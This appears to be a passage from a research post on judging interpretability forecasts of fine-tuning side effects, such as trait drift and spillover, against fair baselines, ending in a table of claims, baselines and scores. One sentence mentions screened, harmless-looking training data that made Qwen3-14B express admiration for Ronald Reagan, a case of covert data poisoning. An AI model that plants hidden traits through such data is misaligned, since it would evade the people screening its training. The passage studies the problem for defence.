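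A new method also needs a suitable task. Detecting harmful requests suited ordinary probes because plenty of labelled examples were available. Interpretability may work better where nobody has examples that isolate the problem. In one such case, researchers used autoencoder features to remove a gender bias from a classifier that guessed people's professions, without any examples labelled by gender. But deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well, so it is worth looking for a simple baseline even when a task seems to have none.

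Activation-based forecasts of side effects probably have their best chance of beating simple methods on data that looks harmless to every reader, such as the screened examples that trained Qwen3-14B to express admiration for Ronald Reagan. If the forecasts can't win there, spending more time on easier datasets is unlikely to help. Researchers can reasonably keep working on a method that loses, as long as they publish the comparison. They can then repeat the same test on later versions of the method.

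### Explaining the baseline itself

Drift describes what usually happens, which still needs explaining. A forecast that explains drift could get no credit under a rule that counts only what a forecast adds beyond the recipient mean.

An invented example shows how misleading this could be. Suppose the recipient mean correlates 0.58 with spillover, as drift did, and a forecast from geometry correlates 0.8 with the recipient mean. If geometry has no other connection to spillover, the forecast correlates 0.8 × 0.58 = 0.46 with spillover, and its gain over the recipient mean is zero. But for a model or trait whose side effects haven't been measured, the forecast would be nearly as good as the recipient mean and would require no training runs.

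Reporting both how well the forecast does alone and how much it adds to the averages solves most of this problem. To support the claim that geometry explains drift, researchers should also try to predict the recipient means for traits held out from the analysis. Good baselines for that task would be each trait's headroom and the gap between the assistant and its base model, since Hunter and colleagues found that gap to be closely related to drift in Qwen3.5-9B. Geometry doesn't yet explain much if it adds no information beyond the gap.

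### Matching the baseline to the claim

A fair baseline is the best guess available to somebody who has the same information as the forecaster except for the model's internals. That guess depends on what the forecast claims to predict:

| Claim | Fair baseline | Suitable score |
|---|---|---|
| Size: how much a trait will change | The average size of the recipient's past changes, ignoring their direction | Skill score, or the share of large effects found with a fixed number of tests |
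| Direction: whether a trait will rise or fall | The recipient's usual direction | Share of directions predicted correctly |
| Choice of dataset: which one will affect a given trait least | A language model's rating of each dataset, or text embeddings | Correlation within a recipient, or the change after training on the chosen dataset compared with a random choice |
| New trait: how a trait that nobody has measured will change | The change when a system prompt asks for the donor trait, or the measured changes in traits with similar descriptions | Correlation or skill score on held-out recipients |
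| New model: how a model that nobody has fine-tuned will change | Other models' results after the same training, or their recipient means if the dataset is new too | Skill score on held-out models |
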